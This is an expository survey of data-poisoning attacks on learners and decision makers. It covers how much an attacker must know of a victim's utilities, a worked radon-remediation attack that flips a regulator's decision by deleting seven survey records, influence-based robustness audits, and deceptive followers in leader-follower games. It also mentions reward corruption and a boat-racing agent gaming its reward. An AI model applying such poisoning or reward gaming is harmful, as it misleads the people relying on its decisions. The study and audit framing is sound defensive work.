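# What an attacker must know about a learner's utility function to poison it, and whether poisoning works on a learner that can detect it

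## Poisoning, utility functions and what each side knows

A poisoning attack changes a learning system's later behavior by corrupting the training examples, rewards or answers it learns from. The attacker does not have to break into the system, because the system's own learning procedure makes the change. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms.

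A spam filter, for example, learns which words indicate spam from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. NIST describes a 2008 attack in which the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter trains on these messages, learns to associate those words with spam, and starts blocking legitimate mail. Once it blocks enough, the owner has little reason to keep it on.

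An attack on a finished model, which security researchers call evasion, can look almost the same as poisoning. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added one innocent word to each spam message sent to a trained filter. The share of spam that the filter missed rose from 19% to 50%, while its results on legitimate mail did not change. In both attacks the spammer hides harmless words in junk mail. Evasion gets a message past the filter, whereas in poisoning the filter later learns from the message, which changes how it treats everybody's mail from then on. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, also distinguish poisoning from attacks that alter a model's parameters or structure directly. Those attacks require access to the model itself, while a poisoner only needs to influence the data, the rewards or the responses.

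The 2008 attack was indiscriminate, since it aimed to make the filter useless. Other attackers want a specific result, such as one product at the top of a recommender's list or one action from a decision maker. They must work out which evidence would change the victim's choice, and that depends on the victim's utility function.

### Why only the gaps matter

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the decision maker values more. When outcomes are uncertain, the decision maker calculates each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Under expected utility theory, the decision maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to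 carry an umbrella.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The walker takes the umbrella because its expected utility is higher by 1. Multiplying every utility by 3 and adding 7 doesn't change that choice. Taking the umbrella is then worth 22 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 7 in rain and 37 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 37 = 19, and the margin grows to 3. In general, if every utility U becomes aU + b, with a positive, then every expected utility EU becomes a·EU + b. The constant b cancels when the walker compares two options, and the factor a multiplies the difference without changing its sign.

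An attacker therefore needs to know at most the utility gaps between the options. The umbrella is better by 5 in rain and worse by 5 in the dry. If the walker gives rain probability p, the expected gap is 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5, which is positive when p exceeds 0.5. An attacker who wants the walker to leave the umbrella at home must corrupt the weather records until the walker's estimate drops from 0.6 to below 0.5. The rescaled utilities give an expected gap of 30p − 15 and the same threshold. Any utility that both options share also cancels. If rain lowers the walker's utility by a further 20 with or without the umbrella, the gap in rain is still 5, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much the walker dislikes rain itself.

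But an attacker needs to know more than how the victim ranks the outcomes. The encyclopedia gives a second set of utilities, with 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unburdened. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4, and the walker would take it only if the probability of rain exceeded two thirds. An attacker who knows only the ranking cannot tell whether it has to change the walker's beliefs or whether the walker would already do what the attacker wants.

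The same reasoning covers any finite list of options. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) subtracts the utility of the attacker's target action from the utility of each competing action, for every possible state of the facts. With K actions, this gives K − 1 gaps. The victim picks the target as its single best action exactly when every gap has a negative expected value under the beliefs that the poisoned data produce. For a one-off decision, such as the household radon decision worked through later, this condition also defines a successful attack.

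### What the attacker may know

An attacker may or may not know each of four things: the victim's utility function, its learning algorithm, its data, and the environment in which it acts. In practice, an attacker can know some of these without knowing the others. A spammer may know that a filter uses a standard statistical method but not how its owner weighs losing an invoice against receiving an unwanted advertisement. An attacker may also know a model, including its parameters, without having seen the training data, which is one of the intermediate cases that NIST lists.

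An attacker that does not know the environment can fail in a different way. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) gives a small example in which an attacker wants to reduce a learner's total reward. The attacker steers the learner into the action with the lower immediate reward, but that action leads, several steps later, to a state with a much higher reward. The attacker knew the immediate rewards but not where the actions led, so it made the learner better off.

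Standard security terminology barely covers utilities. NIST describes full knowledge of a system as knowledge of the training data, the model architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). This is probably because the victims in most of this literature are classifiers, and attackers already know that a classifier aims to get the labels right. Naveiro and colleagues have to add the utility function to the list explicitly because their attacker targets a decision.

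Victims also differ in what information they have about their own utilities. The walker with the umbrella knows how bad getting wet would be. A reinforcement learner starts without such information. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The reward signal is its only evidence about what is worth doing, and an attacker may control that signal.

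*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward from the observed reward. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one example, a household robot steps into the shower and the water shorts out its reward sensor, making the reading jump to the maximum. An attacker with access to the sensor could produce the same reading on purpose.

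They then prove that if the true reward and the corruption can both be anything, no learner can do well. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every environment has a mirror image in which the true reward is one minus the original and the corruption hides the reversal. The learner sees identical signals in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall that any learner could suffer. If the robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one. So poisoned evidence can mislead a decision maker with a fixed utility function about the facts, and a reinforcement learner about both the facts and what is good.

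Security researchers sort attackers by how much they know. A white-box, or complete-information, attacker knows everything relevant about the victim, including its utility function. A black-box attacker starts without this knowledge and can only watch the victim's behaviour or probe it. A grey-box, or partial-knowledge, attacker has some of the facts, or estimates of them.

These labels mean different things in different papers. In Sun and colleagues' work, a white-box attacker knows the learner's algorithm and current behaviour but not the environment. Their black-box attacker lacks the learner's model but observes every state, action and reward that passes between the learner and the environment. NIST's black-box attacker can at most submit queries. A report that a black-box attack succeeded is therefore hard to interpret without checking which of the four kinds of knowledge the attacker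 lacked.

Rios Insua and colleagues think attackers almost never have complete information, except perhaps insiders, and regard partial knowledge as the usual case in security. NIST agrees that complete information is a very strong assumption, but defends it as a way to test systems and their defences against the worst case. The assumption is still in use. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who sees the model's parameter values at every training step. This is sensible for a guarantee, because a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones with the same powers to alter the data. The assumption is much less useful for showing that an attack is dangerous in practice, because an attack that needs the victim's exact utilities may fail when the attacker has to guess them.

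The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a well-known workaround for attackers without inside access. They build a surrogate model, design the poison against it, and count on the effect carrying over to the real target. A surrogate can stand in for an unknown algorithm or unknown data, but it does not reveal how the victim values outcomes, so the attacker must either study the victim's choices or find an attack that works whatever the victim's utilities are.

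### What the victim may suspect

An unaware victim assumes that its data come from a benign process. Ordinary Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, makes this assumption, which Naveiro and colleagues call "foundational but fragile". A victim may instead check for corruption, for example by using a statistical test to compare its observations with what honest data should look like, and react when the mismatch grows too large. Or it may model the attacker, estimating what someone with the attacker's aims and means would have done to the data, and adjust its conclusions accordingly.

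Rios Insua and colleagues favour modelling the attacker, but they object to standard game-theoretic analyses, which assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and other parameters. This assumption is doubtful in security because adversaries hide information. Rios Insua and colleagues instead have the defender assign probabilities to what it does not know about the attacker. A victim that wants to anticipate an attack needs to know something about the attacker's utility function, just as the attacker needs to know something about the victim's.

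A learner can tolerate a poisoning attack without detecting it. NIST distinguishes cleaning the training data from changing the training method. Cleaning tries to find and remove the poisoned records; one early version for spam filters excluded any message that lowered the filter's accuracy when added to the training set. Robust training keeps the records and limits the damage they can do, for instance by training several models and combining their predictions by vote. A learner that detects an attack must still decide what to do next, and detection alone does not reveal what the honest data would have been.

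Cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a large share of it than when the attack is small and stealthy, and some methods of tolerating poison make the model less accurate on clean data. Analyses also limit how much the attacker can change, partly because the attacker may be detected. Naveiro and colleagues cap the number of records the attacker deletes or duplicates, to represent both its limited resources and its wish to stay unnoticed. Sun and colleagues limit both the number of training rounds the attacker may tamper with and how much it may change in each.

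### Bandits, Markov decision processes and leader-follower games

The simplest setting for repeated choice is the multi-armed bandit. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a random reward from that arm alone. It does not know the arms' average rewards, so it has to divide its rounds between arms it has hardly tried and the arm that looks best so far. An attacker can alter each reward before the learner sees it. The attack usually counts as successful if, over a long run, the learner pulls the attacker's target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds and the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

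Regret measures how much less reward a learner collects than it could have. In a bandit, the benchmark is the single arm that was best in hindsight, and a no-regret learner's average payoff approaches that arm's. This guarantee does not protect against poisoning, because the learner can use only the rewards it observes. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets. It earned a high observed reward but lost every race. Such a learner may have almost no regret in observed reward but large regret in true reward.

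In a Markov decision process, the learner's action in each state earns a reward and also affects which state comes next. Later rewards usually count for a little less than immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success for the attacker. In targeted poisoning, the learner ends up with a policy close to one the attacker chose in advance. In untargeted poisoning, the attacker makes the learner's total reward as low as it can. The untargeted goal is usually harder for an attacker who doesn't know the environment, because the attacker must first discover which behaviour is worst and then teach it.

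The invariance of choice has an exception when a task can end. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define positive scaling and constant shifts for reward functions. Neither changes which policies are best in a process that runs forever with discounted rewards. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, a bonus of c on every step adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's total discounted reward. But if the task can end, a large enough bonus makes it best for the learner to prolong the task, while a large enough penalty makes it best to finish as fast as possible. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) therefore restricts such shifts to tasks without an end. It also cites experiments in which a common learning algorithm did poorly on two small tasks because all the rewards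 shared an offset, so a shift that doesn't change the best policy can still keep an algorithm from finding it.

In a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and responds. Rios Insua and colleagues describe versions in which the defender leads by fixing a predictive model and the attacker follows by choosing how to distort the data. A leader who knows the follower's payoffs can predict the response to each possible commitment and choose the best one for itself. A leader who does not know them has to learn them from the follower's responses, so the follower can try to mislead the leader by responding as though its payoffs were different. The attack succeeds if the leader then commits to a strategy that gives the follower a higher true payoff than the strategy the leader would have chosen after honest responses.

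## A poisoned radon decision: an attacker who knows the victim's utility function

A regulator in Minnesota must decide whether to order radon remediation for a new home in Lake County. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and collects in buildings. Nobody has measured the level in this home, so the regulator predicts it from a survey of other homes. A developer who wants to avoid the order gets access to the survey first and deletes a few records. Naveiro and colleagues built this scenario on real survey data to see how few deletions would change the regulator's decision.

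Their developer is a white-box attacker, who knows the survey data, the regulator's prior (its beliefs before it sees the data), its likelihood (its model of how the readings arise) and its utility function. The regulator suspects nothing. Naveiro and colleagues treat this as the natural benchmark for how vulnerable a decision is to an informed attacker. It is also the easiest case for the attacker, so it is a good baseline for measuring how much a small mistake about the regulator's utilities would hurt the attacker.

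### The regulator's choice

The survey covers 919 homes in 85 counties. Each record gives the home's radon level in picocuries per litre, its county, and whether the reading comes from the basement or the first floor. The data also include the uranium concentration in each county's soil.

The regulator uses a hierarchical model that pools information across counties. Each county has a typical radon level on a logarithmic scale, and these levels vary around a linear function of soil uranium. Individual homes vary around their county's level, with an adjustment for the floor. The estimate for a county with few readings therefore depends heavily on data from the rest of the state.

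Remediation costs 2,000 at any radon level. Doing nothing has a health cost of 700 for each picocurie per litre, capped at 50,000. The cap applies only above about 71 picocuries per litre, which is higher than any reading in the survey. The regulator's utilities are the negatives of these costs. They depend on the radon level in the new home and not directly on the model's parameters. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) describes this setup as more natural when a decision affects a later outcome. The regulator therefore has to average the health cost over its uncertainty about the parameters and over the scatter between homes.

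On the full survey, the expected health cost of leaving the new home's basement alone is about 2,188. That exceeds 2,000, so the regulator orders remediation. The utility gap between remediation and doing nothing is about 188, and the developer has to push it below zero.

### From target beliefs to target decisions

An attack of this kind amounts to a list of weights, one for each record. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 or more adds copies. If θ stands for all the model's unknown parameters and X₁ to Xₙ for the records, the regulator's posterior (its beliefs after seeing the altered data) is

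p(θ | X, w) ∝ p(θ) × p(X₁ | θ)^w₁ × p(X₂ | θ)^w₂ × … × p(Xₙ | θ)^wₙ

When every weight is 1, this is the ordinary posterior. The attacker looks for weights that move it in a useful direction, using at most B deletions and extra copies in total. A second limit caps the number of copies of any one record. In the radon case, the developer can only delete records, and cannot delete those for homes in Lake County.

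*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) introduced this attack, which the later work calls posterior attraction. The attacker specifies a complete target posterior and chooses the weights that bring the victim's posterior as close to it as possible. Closeness here means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a follow-up by Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday (2026), the attacker can alter the values in the records but still needs a complete target posterior.

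Specifying a complete target takes some work. In one experiment, Carreau and colleagues wanted a model of Boston house prices to show no effect of the number of rooms. They fitted the model to the true data, then set the coefficient for rooms to zero and left the others unchanged. They generated a synthetic dataset from this altered model and used the posterior from that dataset as the target. Changing about 7% of the 404 records then cut the rooms coefficient from 3.2 to 0.8, while the estimated effect of a house's age hardly changed.

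An attacker may value that precision, but a developer who wants one decision reversed has no reason to care what the regulator believes about uranium. A complete target is also harder to reach. Naveiro and colleagues show this with 200 simulated records and two correlated predictors, where the attacker tries to push the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With a budget of 100 changes, an attack on that coefficient's average alone moved it essentially to 0, while an attack that also had to match the rest of a full target moved it only to about 0.5. However, the narrower attack also moved the second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7, while the other attack left it near −0.6. A victim with firm expectations about the second coefficient might notice the change of sign.

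To make narrow targets possible, Naveiro and colleagues replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, which can compare two distributions through the averages of a few chosen quantities and ignore everything else. If those quantities are the utility gaps, the attacker is targeting a decision. For a target action d_A and each competing action dₖ, the gap is

gₖ(θ) = u(dₖ, θ) − u(d_A, θ)

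and, as before, the attack succeeds exactly when the posterior average of every gₖ is negative. Two posteriors that agree on these averages lead to the same choice, however much they disagree about everything else. That is why the attacker doesn't have to specify a whole posterior. In the radon case, with only two actions, it has to control a single average.

The attacker aims for expected gaps of −γ, for some positive margin γ, rather than zero, where the victim would be indifferent. The attack tries to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the expected gaps and −γ. If this sum is below γ², every expected gap is less than γ away from −γ and therefore negative, so the attack succeeds even if the gaps don't equal −γ exactly. In the radon attack, γ is 50.

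The attacker must still choose which records to reweight. A small change in the weight of record i changes the expected gap at a rate equal to the covariance, under the current posterior, between the gap and that record's log-likelihood. A home supports the remediation order if the parameter values that make its reading likely also tend to make remediation worthwhile. Deleting such homes lowers the expected gap. The attacker can estimate these covariances from posterior draws, which users of modern Bayesian software produce anyway. The main method lets the weights take fractional values, moves them in small steps, re-estimates the covariances after each step, and rounds the weights to whole numbers at the end.

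This procedure may not find the best possible attack. The accompanying theorem guarantees only an approximate stationary point of the fractional problem, and it assumes exact independent draws, which the radon experiment didn't have. The deletion counts are therefore upper limits on the number of deletions a perfect attacker would need.

### Seven deletions out of 919

Deleting seven homes, or 0.76% of the survey, lowered the expected health cost from about 2,188 to 1,976. The gap went from 188 to −24, so doing nothing became the regulator's best choice. The attack missed its target of −50 by 26, which is within the margin. Seven deletions was the smallest budget that worked with these settings. After six, the expected gap was 0.0, with a standard error of about 2 from random sampling, so the decision did not reverse.

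None of the seven homes was in Lake County. Two were in Carver County, two in Marshall, and one each in Cottonwood, McLeod and St. Louis. Their removal affected Lake County because the counties share information in the model, and Naveiro and colleagues separate two routes. The deletions lowered the radon level that the model predicts for Lake County, which took about 173 off the expected health cost. They also reduced the estimated scatter between homes, which took off another 46. (These two figures come from a slightly simpler calculation that plugs in average parameter values, so they add up to 219 and not exactly 212.)

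Scatter matters because the model works with logarithms. If the logarithm of a home's radon level has mean m and variance σ², the average radon level, ignoring the cap, is exp(m + σ²/2). More scatter raises the average even when the typical home stays the same, because more homes have very high levels. An unusually low reading widens the estimated scatter just as an unusually high one does. This is probably why the attack removed two Carver County homes with low readings, even though low readings would seem to help the developer. The expected health cost in Carver County itself went up.

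The number of deletions needed, seven, depends partly on the county. Naveiro and colleagues picked Lake County because the regulator favours remediation there by a modest margin, 188 on a cost of 2,000. In a county with a larger margin, the attacker would have needed more deletions or might not have been able to change the decision at all.

In the paper's other experiment on real data, the attacker targets a belief. The data are 152 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse, and the imagined victim is a local regulator who might restrict building on flood-prone land if frequently flooded sites contain more zinc. On the full data, the estimated effect of frequent flooding is 0.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting 20 sites, 13% of the data, reduced the estimate to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. This attacker never uses the regulator's utility function.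 It removes nearly all the evidence for a link and counts on the regulator to lose interest, whatever the regulator's exact priorities. The radon attacker removed a far smaller share of the data but had to know the regulator's threshold. The two datasets differ too much for a strict comparison, but it is plausible that an attacker can make up for knowing less by deleting more data.

### How wrong the attacker can be

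Naveiro and colleagues' figures are enough to work out what would happen if the attacker misjudged the utility function, a case they don't consider. Suppose the developer plans the attack assuming a remediation cost of 2,000 and a health constant of 700, and deletes the same seven homes, but the regulator's true values are different.

The regulator orders remediation when the expected health cost exceeds the remediation cost. The deletions lower the expected health cost from 2,188 to 1,976, so they reverse the decision only if the true remediation cost lies between those two figures. If it is below 1,976, the regulator orders remediation despite the deletions. If it is above 2,188, the regulator would have left the home alone without any attack, and the developer took a risk without gaining anything.

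We can instead hold the remediation cost at 2,000 and vary the health constant. If we ignore the cap, the expected health cost is proportional to this constant. With the altered survey, the expected health cost is 1,976 at a constant of 700, so it reaches 2,000 at 700 × 2,000/1,976, or about 708. With the full survey, it reaches 2,000 at a constant of about 640.

| True health constant | Decision on the full survey | Decision after the seven deletions |
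|---|---|---|
| Below 640 | No action | No action |
| 640 to 708 | Remediate | No action |
| Above 708 | Remediate | Remediate |

The attack therefore fails if the regulator cares about radon 1.2% more than the developer assumed. Sampling error in the published figures shifts this limit by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

Only the ratio of the remediation cost to the health constant matters, for the same reason that rescaling the utilities in the umbrella example changed nothing. With a remediation cost of 2,000 and a health constant of 700, remediation is worthwhile above an expected level of 2.86 picocuries per litre. The predicted level for the new home is 3.13 with the full survey and 2.82 with the altered one, so the alteration reverses the decision. A developer who overestimates both numbers by 10% still gets the ratio right, and the attack still works. But if the true remediation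 cost is 1% lower than the developer thought and the true health constant is 1% higher, the break-even level drops to 2.80 and the attack fails, because 2.82 is still high enough to justify remediation.

Some victims' ratios are easier to estimate that closely than others. The developer can estimate the remediation cost well by asking contractors. The health constant converts radon exposure into money, so it depends on how much the regulator values health, which the regulator may never have written down. But if the regulator publishes the predicted radon level at which it orders remediation, the attacker can get the ratio directly from that level.

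Even with a 1.2% tolerance, the attack can help a developer who is unsure of the health constant. Suppose the developer's uncertainty about the constant follows a normal distribution centred on 700 with a standard deviation of 35, or 5%. The seven deletions then raise the chance that the regulator leaves the home alone from about 4% to about 60%, compared with near-certainty in the white-box case.

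Not knowing the victim's prior can hinder an attacker less than not knowing the utility function. Carreau and colleagues repeated their Boston attack with a different prior and found that the attack altered similar records, so they suggest that an attacker with plenty of data may not need the victim's true prior. A prior usually has less influence on the posterior as data accumulate. The utility function's influence does not fade in this way, because it sets the threshold that the posterior has to cross, and that threshold does not change with the size of the survey.

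The cutoff is also sharp because the choice is all or nothing. Naveiro and colleagues extend their method to continuous decisions, such as how much to spend, where the attacker tries to make the slope of the victim's expected utility zero at the target amount. If the expected utility curves downwards strongly enough everywhere, a small leftover slope, including one caused by the attacker's mistake about the utilities, still leaves the victim's choice close to the target. An attacker who wanted the regulator to spend 1,000 on ventilation, and slightly misjudged its priorities, would then get a figure near 1,000.

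### Buying a larger margin

The tolerance is small because the budget is small. An attacker who stops at the first deletion that reverses the decision has at most the slack that deletion provided. The seventh deletion moved the expected gap by about 24, and the first six moved it by about 31 each on average, or between 1% and 2% of the remediation cost. An attacker who wants to guard against its own errors has to keep deleting after the decision has flipped.

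The attacker can allow for error in its estimate of the health constant by setting a larger γ. For the attack to work when the constant is 5% higher than expected, the developer's expected health cost must be below 2,000/1.05, or about 1,905, which means a gap of −95. For a 10% error, the gap must be −182. If each further deletion moves the gap by 24 to 31, allowing for a 5% error takes about ten deletions in total, and allowing for 10% takes thirteen or fourteen. These are rough extrapolations. The attacker deletes the most effective records first, so later deletions may have less effect, although deletions can also reinforce each other.

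The developer has to choose γ with this in mind, because the method penalises overshooting as well as falling short. With γ at 50, it would treat a gap of −182 as a large error. Even if the attack had reached the published margin, the protection would have been modest, because a gap of −50 allows for a health constant of up to about 718, which is 2.6% too high.

An attacker considering several candidate utility functions could also include the gaps for each one and try to make them all negative. In the radon case, the attacker need only plan for the regulator who cares most about health, since deletions that lead this regulator to do nothing would lead the others to do nothing too. With more than two actions, deletions that help with one candidate may hurt with another, and the attack could become much harder.

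Even fourteen deletions would be only 1.5% of the survey, so in this example the attacker can hedge against a 10% error if nobody is checking for missing records. Hedging does double the number of records a check could find missing.

### What the attack assumes about detection

Naveiro and colleagues account for detection only by restricting the attacker. They cap the number of changes, and they rule out deletions in Lake County to make the attack more subtle, presumably because a suspicious regulator would look there first. They don't test the altered survey for tampering or estimate how the chance of discovery grows with the number of deletions, so the experiment doesn't show whether seven deletions would go undetected and fourteen would be caught.

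Carreau and colleagues describe their victim as "oblivious", with no model of an opponent. They consider one simple defence, removing duplicate records. This can throw away valid data, because real datasets often contain genuine duplicates, and an attacker can get around it by using only deletions, which they consider far harder to detect. That seems right for a defender who has only the altered file, because every record left in it is real. It's less clear for a defender with outside information. A regulator who knows that the survey covered 919 homes could count the rows and see that seven are missing.

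Naveiro and colleagues say their purpose is defensive, and they leave defences against poisoning to future work. They note that existing Bayesian models of the opponent cover evasion but not poisoning.

### The same calculation as an audit

Statisticians studied how few records can decide a conclusion before anyone used the answer for an attack. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) tests whether findings in economics depend on a handful of observations. If they do, a few lost questionnaires or a slightly different population could reverse those findings.

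Checking every subset is impractical, since there are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose seven homes from 919. Broderick and colleagues instead give each record a weight and calculate how quickly the conclusion changes as that weight moves away from 1. They rank the records by this influence score and add up the largest scores until the total is big enough to reverse the conclusion. This takes one run of the original analysis, a quick calculation for each record, and a sort. The analyst then reruns the analysis without the chosen records to check whether the conclusion reverses. A reversal proves that the conclusion is fragile, but if there is none, a different set of records might still reverse it.

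Their results varied a lot. In a study of Medicaid in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of the programme's effect on some health outcomes. In a trial of microcredit in Mexico, removing one observation out of about 16,500 reversed the sign of the average effect on profit. Other findings held after 5% or 10% of the data was removed. Broderick and colleagues trace the fragility to a weak signal relative to the noise. It doesn't go away with a larger sample or show up in standard errors. They advise researchers to treat a fragile result as less likely to hold elsewhere, but not to discard it.

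The Mexican trial also shows why the victim's decision rule matters. Deleting one record is enough to change the sign of the estimated effect in a simple regression. Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, extended the audit to Bayesian analyses and found that removing at most 0.1% of the records changed the sign there too. Carreau and colleagues attempted a harder change on the same data. By deleting or duplicating 20 of the 16,560 records, they moved the estimated effect from −4.71, with an interval that included zero, to 6.28, with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43. An attacker who thinks that a policymaker will act on the sign alone might remove one record and stop, but that attack fails if the policymaker waits for an interval entirely above zero.

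An audit that ranks the records only once can miss fragility. Naveiro and colleagues tried a one-pass attack on the Meuse data that is essentially the influence ranking of Broderick and colleagues, and it never reached its target, even with 40 deletions. A method that re-estimated the influences after each deletion needed 30. Methods that used fractional weights and rounded them at the end were already close with 20. Picking records by intuition also worked poorly. Deleting the 20 sites that most obviously supported a flooding effect lowered the estimate only to 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero. The successful attack removed only 8 of those 20 sites.

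Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, explain how this can happen in ordinary regression. When an analyst deletes a set of records, the change in the slope is a ratio. The numerator adds up what each deleted record contributed to the fit, and the denominator measures how much variation in the predictor remains. Each deletion shrinks the denominator, so the effect of the next one depends on which records have already gone. In their five-point example, the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three, so a search that begins with that point can never find the right set. Their faster method does find it. The method scores each record using a guess at the largest achievable change, takes the records with the highest scores, updates the guess, and repeats until the set stops changing. The answer is exact for a single slope with fixed inputs.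 By comparison, checking every set of 10 records out of 100 would take about 200 days.

That method does not cover hierarchical models like the one in the radon study, and Nguyen and colleagues report mixed accuracy for their own approximation in such models. A regulator auditing the radon decision would do better to run the attack of Naveiro and colleagues on its own survey, then refit the model without the homes the attack selects. The regulator meets the white-box assumption because it has the data and knows its own prior, likelihood and utility function. It would learn that the remediation decision for the home depends on seven of the 919 records, and it could repeat the audit with other values of the health constant if it is unsure of its priorities.

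An audit can also help after an attack. The developer's seven deletions leave the regulator with a gap of −24, and deleting a single home from this survey can move the gap by about that much. An audit of the altered survey would therefore probably find that removing one or two more homes, this time ones that favour doing nothing, restores the remediation order, so the regulator would know not to rely on the result. The audit would help less if the developer had deleted fourteen homes to guard against misjudging the utilities, because the conclusion would look more robust.

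The decision on the full survey was fragile too, so fragility is not evidence of tampering. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) presents a test, for linear regression, of whether a small set of records has more influence than ordinary sampling variation would produce. The test estimates how large the greatest influence usually is by splitting the rest of the data into blocks and recording the maximum in each. It could flag records that an attacker had added or copied, but it can't examine the seven missing homes because it works only on records still in the file.

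## A follower who learns the leader's payoffs by lying to it

The radon developer tampered with records that other people had produced. In a leader-follower game, the attacker is the follower, and it produces the data itself, because a leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs has to learn them from the follower's reports or responses.

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, describe imitative deception, in which the follower picks a false set of payoffs and behaves exactly as someone with those payoffs would. In their example, a security agency can patrol only one of two conservation areas, and a poacher's profits vary with black-market prices. The agency knows the two sets of payoffs the poacher might have, but not which one is current. If a poacher of the first type responds honestly, the agency patrols area 1 three quarters of the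 time, and the poacher earns nothing on average. If this poacher imitates the second type, the agency splits its patrols evenly, the poacher earns 1, and the agency's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. The agency can't detect the lie from the responses, because they fit a type it considers possible.

This poacher knows the agency's payoffs. In *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) ask whether a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs could learn them by lying. Starting with a follower who knows everything makes it easier to see what this one would have to learn.

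### Which outcomes a lie can produce

Gan and colleagues let the follower choose from a short list of false payoffs. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, allow any payoffs at all. An outcome here is a pair (x, j), where x is the leader's strategy, possibly a random mix of its actions, and j is the follower's response. They prove that some false report leads to (x, j) exactly when

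u_L(x, j) ≥ M, where M = max over y of min over k of u_L(y, k)

Here u_L is the leader's expected payoff, y ranges over all the leader's strategies and k over all the follower's responses. M is the leader's maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the follower does.

No lie can push the leader's payoff below M, because the leader can always play the strategy that guarantees M. To reach an outcome (x, j) that gives the leader at least M, the follower can threaten to respond with j if the leader plays x, and otherwise with whatever hurts the leader most. No other strategy then gives the leader more than M, so x is at least as good as any of them.

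The hard part of the proof is finding payoffs that would make the threatened responses optimal. A follower with real payoffs compares expected utilities, which change linearly with the leader's probabilities. The leader strategies that attract a given response therefore form a region with flat sides, and playing j at exactly x and nowhere else usually doesn't fit that pattern. Birmpas and colleagues construct a payoff matrix that fits and preserves enough of the threat. The construction takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. They build the matrix from the leader's payoffs with the signs reversed, so the follower has to know those payoffs.

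To find its best lie, the follower goes through its possible responses one by one. For each, it finds the leader strategy that gives the follower the highest true payoff while giving the leader at least M. In one family of games, lying can multiply the follower's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor.

Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, extend the analysis to games where players take several turns. The maximin condition still holds if the leader commits to a definite move at each turn. If the leader can randomise, the condition is no longer sufficient, but the follower can still compute its best lie in polynomial time. They assume that the leader's payoffs are public. Their practical example is shoppers who switch credit cards because they suspect a website of setting prices from their purchase history.

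### A ranger and a poacher

In a two-by-two game, a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a park each day, and a poacher hunts in one of them. The ranger gets 1 for being in the same area as the poacher and 0 otherwise. The north is worth 3 to the poacher when the ranger is away and 1 when the ranger is there. The south is worth 0 to the poacher either way. Each cell gives the ranger's payoff and then the poacher's.

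| | Poacher hunts north | Poacher hunts south |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger patrols north | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ranger patrols south | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the share of days on which the ranger patrols the north. Hunting there earns the poacher p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p, which is more than 0 for every p, so an honest poacher always hunts north. The ranger's payoff is then p, so the ranger's best choice is p = 1, which gives both players 1.

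The poacher's best lie depends on the ranger's maximin value. The ranger gets p if the poacher hunts north and 1 − p if the poacher hunts south. The smaller of these is largest at p = 0.5, so the maximin value is 0.5. By the theorem, the poacher can bring about any outcome that gives the ranger at least that much. If the poacher hunts north, p must be at least 0.5. The poacher's true payoff is then 3 − 2p, which is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 2.

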